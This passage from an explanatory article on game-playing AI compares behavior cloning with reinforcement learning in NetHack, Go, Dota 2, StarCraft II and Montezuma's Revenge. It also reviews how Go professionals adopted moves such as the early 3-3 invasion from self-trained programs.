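|---|---|---|
| Best of three offline RL methods | 160 | 201 |
| Clone | 554 | 1,058 |
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | 868 | 2,046 |
| The same, with a cloning loss added | 1,282 | 2,809 |
| AutoAscend | 10,105 | 17,274 |

Most of these agents score about twice as high when playing a Human Monk as when playing random characters, so scores from the two settings can't be compared.

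Offline reinforcement learning did worse than cloning, unlike in StarCraft II. Reinforcement learning with new games did better than cloning, even without demonstrations. The agents that learned without demonstrations sometimes plateaued for a long time and then improved suddenly. Hambro and colleagues attribute these jumps to discoveries such as praying when starving or kicking down locked doors. The jumps were less visible in agents that also learned from AutoAscend, whose games already contained such behavior.

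### More data and missing information

Tuyls and colleagues tested whether the clones just needed larger networks and more data. In an early version of their work, they trained a clone with 33 million parameters on 115 billion steps of AutoAscend's play. It scored 5,218 as a Human Monk, about five times the score of Hambro and colleagues' clone. A later clone reached 7,784 with only 55 billion steps. It used a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its input included the character's inventory.

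In most of the Atari games that Tuyls and colleagues tried, large enough clones matched their teachers, but in NetHack the clones' scores leveled off well below AutoAscend's. This may be partly because AutoAscend bases its decisions on information the clones lack. It keeps track of what it has seen during the game, and the clones predicted its actions better as their memory grew to about 4,000 steps. They improved again when they could see the inventory. If AutoAscend eats because it remembers carrying food, a clone that neither sees nor remembers the food can only guess when to eat. More recordings would make its guesses better calibrated but wouldn't supply the missing information.

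### Gains that depend on the network

Piterbarg and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could close the gap, using several types of network that played random characters. They also recorded which of AutoAscend's strategies was active at each step, so some networks could learn to predict the strategy before the action. During reinforcement learning, all the networks continued to imitate AutoAscend's recorded actions.

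| Network | Clone's score | Score after RL | Clone's mean dungeon level | Mean level after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 | 1,204 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| LSTM with strategy labels | 931 | 1,551 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Transformer and LSTM | 1,318 | 1,326 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| Transformer and LSTM with strategy labels | 1,151 | 1,346 | 1.26 | 1.32 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores of the two LSTM networks by 83% and 67%, but raised those of the networks with a Transformer by only 1% and 17%. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that the simpler LSTM networks gained more because they had not fitted the demonstrations well. The Transformer networks were also slower and less stable to train, and every network got the same 48 hours on one graphics processor, so the Transformer networks might have gained more with more time.

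The best agent seems to have reached its score of 1,551 mainly by learning to stay alive longer near the entrance, where it could go on collecting points. After reinforcement learning, it survived for 64% more turns, and its score rose by almost the same percentage. Its average dungeon level stayed at 1.09, compared with 3.10 for AutoAscend. The levels and turns come from the best of six training runs, while the scores are averages over all six.

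### How fine-tuning destroyed a good clone

A stronger clone gave reinforcement learning a better starting point, but further training could also erase more of what the clone had learned. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) further trained the clone that scored 5,218, playing as a Human Monk. Cloning had not produced a value function, so they first trained one for 500 million steps while keeping the rest of the network fixed. They then applied PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

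| Agent | Mean score | Mean dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5,218 | not listed |
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone | 647 | 1.02 |
| The same, with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| The same, with replayed cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| The same, with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the clone's score by 88% and left the agent slightly worse than one trained from random weights. PPO did not prevent this because it limits only how much each update changes the policy, and many small changes can add up to a large one. The last three agents each had an extra loss to preserve what the clone had learned.

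The clone rarely left the first level, so almost all its early experience in reinforcement learning came from there. As in Minecraft, the updates damaged skills the agent was not yet using, which here were the skills for deeper levels. The agent had lost them by the time it could have reached those levels more often.

Wołczyk and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy agent that has only two weights, w and b. It must walk right along a line to fetch an apple and then walk left to bring it home. Its only input is a number o, which is −c on the way out and +c on the way back. It steps right with probability

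1 / (1 + e^−(w·o + b)).

Suppose c = 0.1 and the agent has practiced only the return trip, which gave it w = −0.4 and b = −4. It walks left 98% of the time on both trips, although it should walk left only on the way back. Reinforcement learning then trains it to walk right on the way out. Because o is small, this training mostly changes b. At w = −1.2 and b = 3.9, the agent correctly walks right 98% of the time on the way out, but it now also walks right 98% of the time on the way back.

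Practicing the return trip would correct this, but the agent can't practice it until it reaches the apple. In the experiments, the agent forgot more when the apple was farther away. It forgot less when c was larger, because w could then do more to distinguish the two trips. A large network has many more ways to keep situations separate, but the NetHack result suggests that these were not enough to prevent forgetting.

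### Rehearsing on the agent's games or the teacher's

Kickstarting adds the form of KL penalty that OpenAI used in Minecraft, averaged over the situations the agent encounters:

L_KS = average over s from the agent's games of Σ π_clone(a|s) · log [π_clone(a|s) / π(a|s)].

The loss for replayed cloning, L_BC, averages the same sum over situations from AutoAscend's games instead. Wołczyk and colleagues used about 8,000 recorded Human Monk games for this. Both methods train the agent to reproduce the clone's action probabilities, but replayed cloning does so in parts of the dungeon that the agent may not have reached.

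Elastic weight consolidation restricts the network's weights instead of its actions. Its loss is

L_EWC = Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,clone)²,

where F_i estimates how much weight i matters to the clone's behavior. It prevented the worst of the collapse, but the agent still finished below the clone.

The difference between kickstarting and replayed cloning is harder to interpret, because the methods also differed in how long they constrained the agent. The coefficient on the kickstarting penalty started at 0.5 and halved about every 35,000 training steps, while the coefficient for replayed cloning stayed at 2, so the kickstarted agent became freer to improve on the clone. Plain fine-tuning also differed slightly from the other runs because it kept a bonus for varied actions that they dropped. That bonus may have contributed to the collapse, but it can't explain why the three protected agents had such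 different scores.

### Starting the agent deeper in the dungeon

To find out what the agents had forgotten, Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 of AutoAscend's games when it first reached level 4 and another 200 when it entered Sokoban. Every 25 million training steps, they had each agent take over from these saved games and measured how many points it added and, in Sokoban, how many pits it filled.

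On level 4, the agent with plain fine-tuning got worse soon after training began. Elastic weight consolidation helped for a while, and kickstarting and replayed cloning helped throughout. The decline means the clone started with some ability on level 4, though it seldom got there by itself. So at least part of the later improvement in score can come from surviving the first level more often and then using skills the clone already had.

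The saved games may make the clone look more capable than it was. It took over characters that AutoAscend had prepared, which were probably stronger and better equipped than those the clone would have brought to level 4 itself.

Replayed cloning preserved the agent's skill in Sokoban better than kickstarting did. Kickstarting used only the agent's own games, which contained no Sokoban levels early in training. Replayed cloning kept training the agent on AutoAscend's recordings, which included those levels.

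The agent lost its Sokoban skill partly because of shared weights and partly because solving the puzzles brings no immediate points. An agent trained on score therefore has an incentive to do something else, although the equipment it could win there would help it later. Preserving a skill is useful only if the agent gets a chance to apply it. In complete games, the agent with replayed cloning averaged 0.00 on the Sokoban measure, while the kickstarted agent, which got deeper into the dungeon, averaged 0.04.

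Wołczyk and colleagues also found this kind of forgetting in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and in simulated robot tasks. In the robot tasks, it disappeared when the agent needed its existing skills at the start of the task instead of the end. This fits the explanation, since the agent then practiced those skills from the beginning of training.

### Catching up with the teacher

AutoAscend scores 17,274 as a Human Monk. The clone reached 30% of that score, and the kickstarted agent, at 10,588, reached 61%. Reinforcement learning therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the clone and AutoAscend. The kickstarted agent's score is slightly higher than AutoAscend's well-known average of 10,105, but that average is for random characters, not just Human Monks.

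The choice of character can change scores by more than the twofold difference in the earlier table. *Katakomba* (2023), a set of tools and benchmarks for NetHack, reports that the same program, AutoAscend, has a median score of 11,356 as a Human Monk and 2,043 as a Human Healer.

Better imitation could also have produced part of the gain. The later clone scored 7,784, which is 2,566 points more than the clone that Wołczyk and colleagues started from. That difference is nearly half of the 5,370 points that reinforcement learning added. The comparison is rough, because the later clone could see its inventory and the kickstarted agent could not. Applying kickstarting to the later clone would show how much reinforcement learning adds to a stronger clone.

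The kickstarted agent could have made all of its improvement with skills that AutoAscend already had. It may have found some tactics of its own, but there is no way to tell from its total score.

Score is also an imperfect measure of progress. Early in the game, it depends mostly on killing monsters and reaching new levels, and expert players can win the game with a low score. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can keep raising its score by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. The best agent from Piterbarg and colleagues may have been doing something like this. The kickstarted agent did more than that, since it explored more of the map, collected more gold and went deeper than the agents trained in other ways. Still, its average dungeon level of 2.66 is very early in the game. Its scores varied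 widely, with many games ending at around 1,000 points and some reaching 50,000.

BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, uses a different measure. Its *NetHack Learning Environment* page defines progress as running from 0% at the start to 100% for a win, based on the dungeon level or the character's experience level, whichever is further along. An agent that stays on the first dungeon level can still make limited progress by gaining experience.

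### NetHack agents in 2026

Neural agents now get further into the dungeon, but NetHack remains unsolved. Matthews and colleagues trained agents for 40 billion steps without demonstrations, rewarding them for revealing new parts of the map rather than for raising the score. In their method, a high-level policy repeatedly chooses how to weight five goals, such as exploring, eating and finding better armor, and a low-level policy pursues that weighted mix.

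The kickstarted agent regularly reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that starts on levels 2 to 4, and the Oracle, a landmark on levels 5 to 9. It found the entrance to Sokoban about twice as often as the next best agent. An agent trained with ordinary PPO entered the Mines in fewer than half of its games, probably because it always went down and never returned to look for an entrance it had missed. The other agents earned a different reward and used a larger set of actions, so the results do not show which agent would play better under equal conditions.

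Language models started far behind in NetHack. The best model in BALROG's early tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes a language-model agent that was also trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Its rewards were based on score, but it was evaluated mainly on BALROG's progress measure.

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could improve at NetHack without changes to their weights. After every ten games, the model reviewed them and revised its notes and programs for the next games. Early on, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 died while trying to pray by typing individual keys. It wrote a rule to pray only through a program it had made, and in a later game the prayer healed it.

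Over 40 rounds of revision, Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. The other five models stayed below 2,000, and two got worse. Because their weights are fixed, the models can't forget in the way that ruined the fine-tuned clone, but they can still write bad notes or ignore good ones.

All these games used a dwarvish Valkyrie, another of the easier characters, and the agents had a written expert guide. AutoAscend's median score with this character is about 8,650, according to *Katakomba*. Its mean is probably higher, since a few very long games usually raise NetHack averages. The language models had at most two hours and 50,000 actions per game, which may have lowered their scores, but on these figures AutoAscend, a hand-written program from 2021, scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5.

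## Why some game agents needed human demonstrations and others did not

Reinforcement learning from random weights achieved very little in StarCraft II and Minecraft. Without human data, DeepMind's StarCraft agent was weaker than the game's "very easy" opponent, and OpenAI's Minecraft agent obtained nothing more advanced than sticks, and those only occasionally. In Go, however, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with random moves, learned only from its own games, and became stronger than every version of AlphaGo trained on human play. Agents have also reached a very high level without demonstrations in chess, Dota 2 and Stratego. Most of the difference comes from what an untrained agent can learn in its first games.

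### What an untrained agent has to learn from

Reinforcement learning can separate good actions from bad ones only if some attempts receive more reward than others. Every game of Go has a winner, so even two players who move at random produce a result to learn from. Self-play keeps the results informative as the agent improves, because it wins about half its games against an equal opponent. Against a much stronger opponent, it would lose every game and have no wins to reinforce.

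Self-play helps less when unskilled players can't finish a game. To win at StarCraft II, a player must build an army and order it to destroy the opponent's buildings, which random players rarely do. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building. Computer-controlled soldiers march on both bases whatever the players do, so even a game between two terrible teams will probably have a winner.

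In a single-player game, an agent can't get early wins by playing an equal opponent. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer collects keys and treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. To get the first key, the explorer must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, take a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder (Salimans and Chen, 2018, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*). An untrained agent has to do all this by chance, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

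The number of available actions also matters, but less than it seems, because an untrained agent's chances of making progress depend on the share of actions that are useful. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report about 250 actions per move in Go and between 8,000 and 80,000 per decision in Dota 2, depending on the hero. StarCraft II has about 10²⁶, but many of them are interchangeable. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *TStarBots* that it matters when a player constructs a certain building, but hardly matters which worker builds it.

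A program that knows the rules exactly and can see the whole position can search by trying out continuations before it moves. The search usually finds a better move than its network's first choice, and the network can then learn from that move. Search is much harder in StarCraft II, where most of the opponent's army is out of sight.

Finally, some tasks depend on human conventions that an agent cannot discover through self-play. Suppose two partners must pick the same door out of two without talking, and people always pick the right-hand one. Two copies of an agent may settle on the left-hand door and succeed every time they play together, but either copy would then fail every time with a human partner. The agent could learn the convention from a few human games, but not from more self-play. Human conventions matter less in a two-player contest, because an agent that plays well enough against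 every strategy doesn't need to know which ones people prefer.

### The same Go network with and without human games

AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search instead of human games. In each position, it ran 1,600 simulations guided by its network and recorded the share of them, q(a), that went to each move a. It trained the network to minimize

(z − v)² − Σ q(a) · log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of that result, and p(a) is the probability it gives to move a. The second term is the behavior cloning loss, with the search's preferences in place of a human player's move.

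Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a second network of the same design on human games from the KGS server. It had nearly the same loss, with q(a) set to 1 for the move the human played and 0 for the rest. They gave the prediction of results much less weight, to stop the network from memorizing who won each game. They then tested the networks on professional games that neither had trained on:

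| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games for 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, trained by self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

(A sentence in the paper gives the human-trained network the advantage in predicting winners, but the errors it lists show the reverse.)

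DeepMind compared the networks' playing strength by combining each with a search of about 0.4 seconds per move. The player trained on human games had the higher Elo rating at first, but the one trained by self-play overtook it within 24 hours. If self-play games accumulated at a steady rate, AlphaGo Zero had played about 1.6 million by then, ten times the 160,000 human games used to train the original AlphaGo's imitation network.

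The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves but worse at winning. A move that differs from the human's lowers prediction accuracy even if it is stronger. But a stronger network does not necessarily play less like humans, since the larger self-play network matched professionals' moves more often than the smaller one did.

This comparison is better evidence than AlphaGo Zero's more famous 100–0 victory over AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Lee had learned partly from human games, but it also had an older type of network. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same set of self-play games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Together, these changes could explain most of the 1,446-point rating difference between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo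 Zero.

The human-trained twin had no reinforcement learning, so comparing the two networks doesn't show whether human games would have been a useful starting point for it. AlphaGo Master provides a closer test because it had the same type of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and quick simulated games, so its human start may not explain the loss, but the result does show that AlphaGo Zero did not need to start from human games.

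AlphaZero, its successor, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and beat leading programs in all three. Berner and colleagues say both programs replaced imitation with tree search, which produces better games to learn from. All three games have exact rules, a fully visible board and a result at the end of every game, so they suit learning without demonstrations about as well as any game can.

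### What replaced demonstrations in other games

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, learned without search or demonstrations. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although the human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost. The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Copies of the same network controlled all five heroes on its team, so the agent did not have to learn any convention for working with human teammates.

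OpenAI Five had a detailed reward instead of demonstrations. Winning was worth 5 points, but the agent also earned 2.25 for destroying an outer tower and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 point whenever a hero died. A hero who collected 500 gold therefore earned 3 points long before the game was decided. OpenAI's team chose these rewards using their own knowledge of what good players try to do, and also wrote fixed rules for buying items. The only data they used from human games was a record of the items people usually buy, which helped them vary the agent's purchases during training.

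Berner and colleagues tested how much the detailed reward mattered by training a smaller agent on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly, but reached 155 on the TrueSkill rating scale, where a random player scores 0 and a hand-written program about 100. A lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games. The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254, so the experiment shows that an agent can get started in Dota 2 with only wins and losses, but not that it can reach the top level that way.

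An enormous amount of play also took the place of human demonstrations. After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent from random weights, using about a fifth of the computation of the original ten-month run. It won over 98% of its games against the original. Judging by the reported batch sizes, even this smaller run processed about 1.8 trillion time steps, or more than 7,000 years of play.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) used neither search nor a detailed reward to learn Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. It reached the top three on Gravon, an online platform for the game. Self-play can cycle among strategies that beat one another, as in rock–paper–scissors. To prevent this, DeepNash's training penalized deviations from a reference policy, much as AlphaStar's did. The reference was a periodically updated earlier version of DeepNash rather than a clone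 of human players, as in AlphaStar.

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 found diamonds without demonstrations partly because its designers made the early steps easier. It could craft an item with one command, and it broke blocks much faster than a player can in the normal game. Faster block-breaking let it collect logs by chance, which is nearly impossible with OpenAI's more realistic controls. It also earned a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. OpenAI's agent, which failed when trained from random weights, therefore faced a quite different task.

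### One recording as a series of starting points

Montezuma's Revenge has few early rewards, and its designers did not build it for research, so agents had no simpler version to practice on. Salimans and Chen solved the problem with one recorded game. They played it themselves, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points.

The agent began each attempt from a saved moment in the recording, at first close to the end, and was never trained to copy the recorded actions. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the recording's score from that point on, the starting point moved a little earlier. When the starting point reached the beginning of the game, the agent could play the whole game without the recording.

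A toy problem shows why this works. An agent walks along a cliff for N steps, and at each step one of two actions makes it fall and start over. The only reward is at the far end. An agent that always starts from the beginning needs about 2ᴺ random steps to reach the reward. If the agent instead starts one step from the end, it finds the reward almost immediately, and each time the starting point moves back a step, it has only one new choice to learn. The total number of steps is then proportional to N². For N = 20, that means a few hundred steps instead of about a million.

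After 50 billion frames of training, Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 points, more than the demonstration it learned from. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about. In their comparison, methods that encouraged exploration without a demonstration had scored at most 6,600, and the best method based on imitation had scored 41,098. Unlike those methods, theirs needed to restart the game from saved moments, and such restarts are impossible in many real tasks.

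The new agent was also fragile. When the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. The agent had learned to play well near one particular route and played poorly away from it.

Go-Explore, a method from Uber AI Labs, found its own routes through the game. It kept an archive of the places it had reached, returned to one of them, explored from there at random and added any new places to the archive. It then trained a network on the best routes it had found, using Salimans and Chen's method of starting near the end. It averaged more than 43,000 points with no human demonstration. The human recording had mainly given the agent access to the later parts of the game, and an agent could also get there by systematically returning to its earlier discoveries.

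### How much credit the demonstrations deserve

When reinforcement learning alone can reach the same level, demonstrations save time. In Go, they saved less than a day on DeepMind's hardware, because AlphaGo Zero, which trained without them, overtook the human-trained player within that time. It would have learned some things much sooner from human games. For example, it learned to handle ladders, a type of capturing sequence that people learn as beginners, only late in training.

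Where reinforcement learning alone fails, demonstrations supply what it could not find in the available amount of play. In such cases, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the final score is due to each. Salimans and Chen's agent was trained entirely by reinforcement learning, but it would have had almost no rewards to learn from without the recording.

Whether a game agent needs human demonstrations depends on how much it can practice. If an agent fails without them, it may have needed ten times as much practice, or no realistic amount may have been enough.

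The demonstrations can also come from a program, as they did in NetHack. *MimicBot* (2021) describes an agent for Bot Bowl, a competition based on a fantasy football board game. A random policy almost never does anything meaningful in this game, so the developers first cloned a simple hand-written bot. When they then trained the clone with ordinary reinforcement learning, its policy collapsed, and they had to combine imitation with reinforcement learning to improve on the clone.

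An agent that learns without demonstrations may still depend on human knowledge. OpenAI Five's rewards and item rules contained such knowledge, as did DreamerV3's crafting commands. AlphaGo Zero comes much closer to learning from the game alone, since DeepMind gave it little beyond the rules, the scoring method and the symmetry of the board.

### Does StarCraft II require human data?

Early evidence suggested that agents might need human demonstrations to learn StarCraft II. In the 2017 paper that introduced the game as a research platform, the first reinforcement learning agents could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent in full games. Two years later, Vinyals and colleagues got a similar result when they trained AlphaStar without human data.

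But Sun and colleagues had already trained a much better agent, TStarBot1, without recorded games. They replaced the game's basic controls with 165 ready-made commands, such as "build a Roach Warren", and used 68 of them in their tests. Hand-written rules chose which worker would build and where, and ruled out anything the player could not yet build. The agent was rewarded only for the result of the game.

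They also made sure the agent could win some games early. Its opponents were randomly chosen from built-in bots of six difficulty levels. An agent that chose among the commands at random scored 13.3% against the easiest bot, with draws counted as half a win, and 0% against the others. After about 7 million games, the trained agent scored 81% against the hardest bot, which sees the whole map and collects resources faster than the rules allow.

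DeepMind's run without human data was far less successful, though it lasted for a similar number of games, about 6 million if each took ten minutes. The two projects used different maps and races, and TStarBot1 trained against the kind of opponent it was tested on. Even so, much of the difficulty seems to come from the game's basic controls, and hand-written commands can remove that difficulty.

An agent can beat the built-in bots and still be far weaker than AlphaStar. Informal estimates put the hardest bot among the top 30% to 50% of human players, while AlphaStar already ranked above 84% of them after imitation alone. TStarBot1 won only 2 of 11 games against people about as good as the hardest bot. It relied on an early attack with cheap units, and lost consistently once a player had worked this out. Sun and colleagues blamed the bots' narrow range of strategies and the difficulty of discovering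 advanced units by chance. AlphaStar had learned from human games, which contained a wider range of strategies.

Later successes against the built-in bots do not settle the question either. In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2022) reached a 94% win rate against the hardest bot with a small network trained on a single machine. They trained the policy from scratch, but they had extracted its ready-made commands from expert players' games, so human data still went into the design of its actions.

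In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave language models a description of StarCraft, its basic controls and an empty file, and let them write and test a program to play it. In three runs against the hardest bot, the programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 test games. The model had no recorded games or example code, but it had probably read a good deal about StarCraft strategy during its own training. It improved the programs by revising their code, not through reinforcement learning.

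None of these agents reached Grandmaster level without human data, but none of the experiments tried reinforcement learning under the conditions that worked in Dota 2. DeepMind's run without human data amounted to about 117 years of play, assuming AlphaStar's usual pace, and rewarded only the result of the game. OpenAI's second Dota 2 agent played more than 60 times as much and received rewards for gold, towers and survival. A fairer test would give a StarCraft agent a comparable amount of play and similar rewards for workers, buildings and battles, then check whether it could also handle the variety of strategies people use on the ladder.

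## Go moves that human players adopted from reinforcement-learned programs

An agent's high win rate against its own clone shows that it has become stronger, but it may have won with moves that people already knew. Go professionals can help tell the difference, because they know past games well enough to notice when a program plays something that people don't. AlphaGo surprised them several times, and they later adopted some of its moves.

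### Move 37

The most famous example comes from the second game of AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone toward the edge, so the opponent gains territory there while the attacker gains influence over the center.

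Professionals usually played shoulder hits against stones on the third line. A shoulder hit against a stone on the fourth line gives the opponent a wider strip of territory, which traditional theory considered too generous. Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) reports that AlphaGo's move 37 shocked the commentators at first, and that they then called it beautiful and creative. Lee took 15 minutes to reply. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later program that learned by self-play, would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same move.

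DeepMind says the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) explains that this was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a human was to play it in that position. The number therefore comes from a model of strong players, presumably one trained to imitate them, and not from a count of games.

The board still had about 325 empty points, so a player choosing at random would have picked this one about 0.3% of the time. The model's estimate of the probability that a human would play there was 30 times lower. Such a small estimate could be wrong by a large factor, because a network's training data contains few examples of any very rare choice.

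Even so, a clone that sampled 10,000 moves in this position would have a 63% chance of playing move 37 at least once. But it would probably play many other strange moves about as often, with no way to identify the good one.

AlphaGo's search and value function could make that distinction. If the version that played Lee still used a clone to guide its search, it would have tried a move this unlikely after about 360,000 simulations, by the threshold in the earlier AlphaGo example. That might have taken about six seconds, since AlphaGo could examine about 60,000 positions per second. After that, the search would have kept exploring the move only if its results were good enough, and those results came partly from a value function trained on AlphaGo's own games.

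Search with a value function can get around the problem of coverage, because the value function can rate a position highly even if players almost never make the move that leads to it, and the search can try that move during the game. DeepMind did not report what AlphaGo would have played without its value network, so it is unclear how much of AlphaGo's choice of move was due to reinforcement learning and how much to search.

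### The early invasion at the 3-3 point

The exact board position in which move 37 was played will probably never occur again, but similar openings recur in thousands of games. Players usually begin in the corners, often on the star point, on the fourth line from both edges. The 3-3 point is diagonally behind it, on the third line from both edges. An opponent who invades there takes the corner, while the player with the star-point stone gets a wall of stones facing the center.

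Lin (2017) writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, an article for the European Go Federation, that before AlphaGo, professionals would have ridiculed invading the corner under a star-point stone with no other stones around it. They thought the defender's wall was worth far more than the invader's corner. They invaded only when approaching the stone from either side was unattractive, for instance because the defender already had stones on both sides.

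The professional Michael Redmond recalled in a commentary for the American Go Association that AlphaGo Master invaded early in only 2 of its 60 online games against professionals, but the invasions still shocked them. He counted about 40 early invasions in a later series of 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself.

AlphaGo also changed what followed the invasion. In the textbook sequence, the invader ends with two exchanges that secure the corner but strengthen the opponent's wall. Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that AlphaGo left these exchanges out. This makes the corner slightly less secure, but the invader can finish the sequence later or escape along the side. Lin calls this a blind spot in Go theory, because everyone who had learned the sequence played those exchanges automatically.

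Professionals soon took the idea further. In April 2017, Li Zhe invaded on the seventh move of a game and argued that the invasion takes away the star-point stone's base, so the wall can become a target. For several weeks afterward, the world champion Ke Jie invaded in almost every official game, once as early as the sixth move. By 2021, one of the defender's standard replies had largely disappeared from top-level openings, according to the Go strategy blog Resigning in Sente (2021).

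Baker and Fan give a second example from the "Magic Sword", a famously complicated family of corner sequences. AlphaGo often gave up access to the outside for territory, which most players would not have considered. The Korean professional Kim Jiseok tried this variation in a tournament and won. But AlphaGo usually played the standard human sequences, so these new ideas were exceptions.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, measured how much corner play changed overall in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They recorded the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where a fight developed, and compared games before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first publicly available program stronger than the best professionals.

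The share of the later period's most common sequence rose from almost 0% before Leela to 18.7% soon afterward. The combined share of each year's four most common sequences rose from between 8% and 13% to as much as 37%. The probability that two randomly chosen games had the same sequence rose from about 0.5% to 5%, as if players had gone from 200 equally common sequences to 20.

The study has no comparison group of players without access to programs. However, the concentration of sequences had been stable for about 15 years, and four of the five sequences that were most common afterward had been rare before 2017. Corner play changed abruptly at that time, and the new programs are by far the most likely cause.

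### Whether professionals played better

The quality of professional play changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply, which suggests that professionals were not just copying the programs' moves as a fashion. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured this on more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using up to the first 60 moves of each game. Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with KataGo's own choice.

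Shin and colleagues also identified the first new move in each game, meaning the move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in their database. This move began to come earlier in the game, and its quality improved more than that of other moves. The table gives quality in percentage points of winning chance, relative to other moves before the new programs:

| Type of move | Before | After |
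|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A player's first move outside known sequences used to lose 0.61 points more than their other moves. Later, the difference was only 0.09 points. But each game has only one such move, so most of the total improvement came from the other moves. Players also made many of those moves in new positions, since 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.

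Memorization does not seem to explain all of the improvement. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also got better. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although players could rarely have memorized the exact position by then. Memorized moves would still be the clearest evidence of what reinforcement learning discovered, because players would have taken them directly from the program.

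*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. After the program Leela was released, players more often chose the move ranked first by Leela Zero, a successor based on AlphaGo Zero, although the rules prohibited them from consulting a program during a game. Before the release, an average move lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's best move. Afterward, this loss shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%.

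Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. If younger players used the programs more, this fits the idea that people were learning from them, but Choi and colleagues had no records of who used them. A better comparison comes from Korean Go players doing military service, who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*).

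This is good evidence that the programs helped people, but weaker evidence of what the programs had learned through reinforcement learning. KataGo and Leela Zero learned from self-play rather than from human games. However, both also search ahead, and none of these studies compared them with an equally strong program trained by imitation. People may also have improved without learning any new moves. Choi and colleagues found that the gain came mainly from fewer and smaller mistakes, and a program can reduce mistakes just by showing people which familiar moves are bad.

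### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ideas inside a program instead of waiting for people to notice them in its games. They used the chess version of AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Its network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred, z⁺, with a worse one, z⁻, and looked for a list of weights v that solved this problem:

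minimize Σ |v_i|, subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t.

Minimizing the sum favors solutions with few nonzero weights. The result, called a concept, picks out something that is at least as strong at each step of the better plan as in the worse one. The search covered positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because those positions were more likely to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late.

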